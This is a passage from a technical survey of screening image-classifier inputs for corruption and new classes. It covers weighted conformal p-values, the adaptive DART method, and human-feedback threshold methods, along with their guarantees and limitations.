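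With correct weights, the average false-alarm rate is again at most α. However, a new input's p-value cannot fall below w(x) / (w(x) + sum of all w_i), where w(x) is its own weight and the w_i are the calibration weights. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 calibration photographs come from a camera that now supplies 90% of the stream. Each photograph from that camera has a weight of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, and the calibration weights add up to 1,000. A new photograph from that camera therefore has a p-value of at least 18 / 1,018 = 1.8%, so a screen set to 1% can never flag it, however badly damaged it is.

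Hennhöfer and Preisach measure the loss of data with the effective sample size, (sum of w_i)² / (sum of w_i²), which is about 62 for the 1,000 photographs in the example. Randomising the p-value, as Deng and Fu did, removes the lower limit, but the screen would then flag a ruined photograph from the main camera only 57% of the time. Hennhöfer and Preisach's method avoids both problems by fitting a smooth curve to the weighted scores, but it guarantees the false-alarm rate only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

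Learned weights can also hide corruption. If ink is much more common in the recent photographs than in the calibration set, the classifier can use it to tell the two sets apart. It will then give inked photographs large weights, which raise their p-values. Hennhöfer and Preisach cap extreme weights, which limits the damage but makes the correction less exact.

Weighting cannot make up for a kind of input missing from the calibration set, as Hennhöfer and colleagues note, so a completely new scanner requires new data. An operator who wants to control the share of alarms that are false also needs a different procedure from Benjamini-Hochberg. Jin and Candès provide one in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023). It computes a separate set of auxiliary p-values for each input to account for dependence among the p-values.

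### Scores that adapt during use

Instead of correcting the threshold, a screen can change its idea of what is normal as inputs arrive. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, propose such a method, DART, for streams in which the same weather or sensor noise affects images of known and new classes alike. DART keeps two prototypes, one average feature vector for known classes and one for new classes, and needs neither labels nor training data:

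1. It divides the first batch into two groups by softmax confidence and averages the features of each group to get the prototypes.
2. For each later image, it measures the distance a to the known-class prototype and b to the new-class prototype. Written as an anomaly score, the result is a / (a + b).
3. It splits the batch at the value that best separates high scores from low ones, leaves out extreme images, and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new average of its group.

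DART does this at several layers and averages the scores. Every tenth batch, it also checks whether the two prototypes have changed places.

Lee, Yang and their co-workers tested DART on ImageNet and five sets of new-class images, applying 15 kinds of severe damage to both. DART's average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the next best method. A Mahalanobis score with fixed reference data fell to 0.26, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. DART also had the highest AUROC on undamaged ImageNet images, at 0.96. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, another adaptive method scored 0.84 and DART scored 0.78.

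In these tests, half of every batch came from new classes, which is far more than most operators will see. In a separate test with a ResNet-50, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.70 when new classes made up 10% of each batch. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the prototypes more slowly kept the AUROC at 0.96 with 10% new-class images and at 0.89 with 1%. But an operator would have to collect new-class images in advance to create the balanced batches.

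DART's scores can also reverse. When images of known classes had the most severe damage and images of new classes had milder damage, the AUROC was below 0.004, so DART ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The check for swapped prototypes relies on softmax confidence, which was probably lower for the badly damaged known images.

DART is meant to pass damaged images of known classes, so it is unsuitable for catching corruption. It also has no set false-alarm rate, because it splits even an entirely clean batch into two groups. A conformal threshold would not solve this, because its score keeps changing after calibration.

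### Thresholds updated from human labels

Two related methods use experts' labels to adjust the screen while it runs. Both count clean inputs as positives, so the "false positive rate" they control is the miss rate. They let the false-alarm rate vary.

In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) have an expert label every flagged input and a random sample of those that pass (20% in their experiments). Each bad input found in the sample counts as five, because the expert sees only about one in five of the inputs that pass. This gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate at any threshold. The method adds a margin for uncertainty to this estimate, then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping the total at or below a set limit, such as 5%.

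Vishwakarma and colleagues proved that, once the expert has found enough bad inputs, the miss rate stays within the limit at all later times with a chosen probability. The margin has to hold for every threshold and every moment at once, because the method keeps updating the threshold as data arrive. The proof assumes that the distributions of clean and bad inputs don't change. In the experiments, they used a smaller margin with constants tuned by simulation, so the proof doesn't strictly cover those results. On CIFAR-10, the miss rate stayed below 5%, while a fixed threshold that passed 95% of clean inputs missed far more bad ones.

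At first the method flags everything, because there is no evidence yet that any threshold is safe. In the paper's simulations, this phase lasted for 1,770 inputs when 20% of inputs were bad and for 14,167 when 2.5% were. In both cases the expert had to find about 354 bad inputs. If only 1% were bad, the expert would have to label about 35,000 inputs before the screen passed any, which few review teams could manage.

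The false-alarm rate at a given miss rate depends on how well the score separates clean inputs from those the screen should catch. With the invented screen, keeping misses to 5% means flagging 61% of clean photographs. If a new camera then raised clean scores by half a standard deviation, the threshold would stay the same because it is set without using clean inputs, so false alarms would rise to 79%.

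When the bad inputs change, old labels give a misleading estimate. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore also tested a version that uses only the most recent bad inputs, such as the last 5,000. With a smaller window, the estimate reflects a change sooner but needs a wider margin, so the screen flags more clean inputs than necessary. If 1% of inputs are bad, even a window of 5,000 would span about half a million inputs. For critical uses, they suggest restarting after a change, which means the screen flags everything until it has collected enough new labels.

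Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use the labels to improve the score. They train a small network on the classifier's features to separate clean inputs from the bad ones found so far, and retrain it as more arrive. After each update, they discard the threshold from training and choose a safe one with the earlier method, using a slightly wider margin because the score has changed. They prove the same kind of limit on the miss rate, which again holds only if the inputs don't change.

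On CIFAR-10, the miss rate stayed below 5% as long as the kind of bad input didn't change. The screen spent longer flagging everything than the version with a fixed score, but by the end it passed more clean inputs, an improvement of over 40% when both started from the energy score. A score trained on past bad inputs is less suited to different ones. When the new classes changed from scenes to objects that looked more like the known classes, the miss rate rose above the limit, and it rose further than with the fixed score before the screen adapted. Yamada and colleagues assumed that the experts' labels were always right, and they tested only new classes, leaving noise and changes in resolution to later work.
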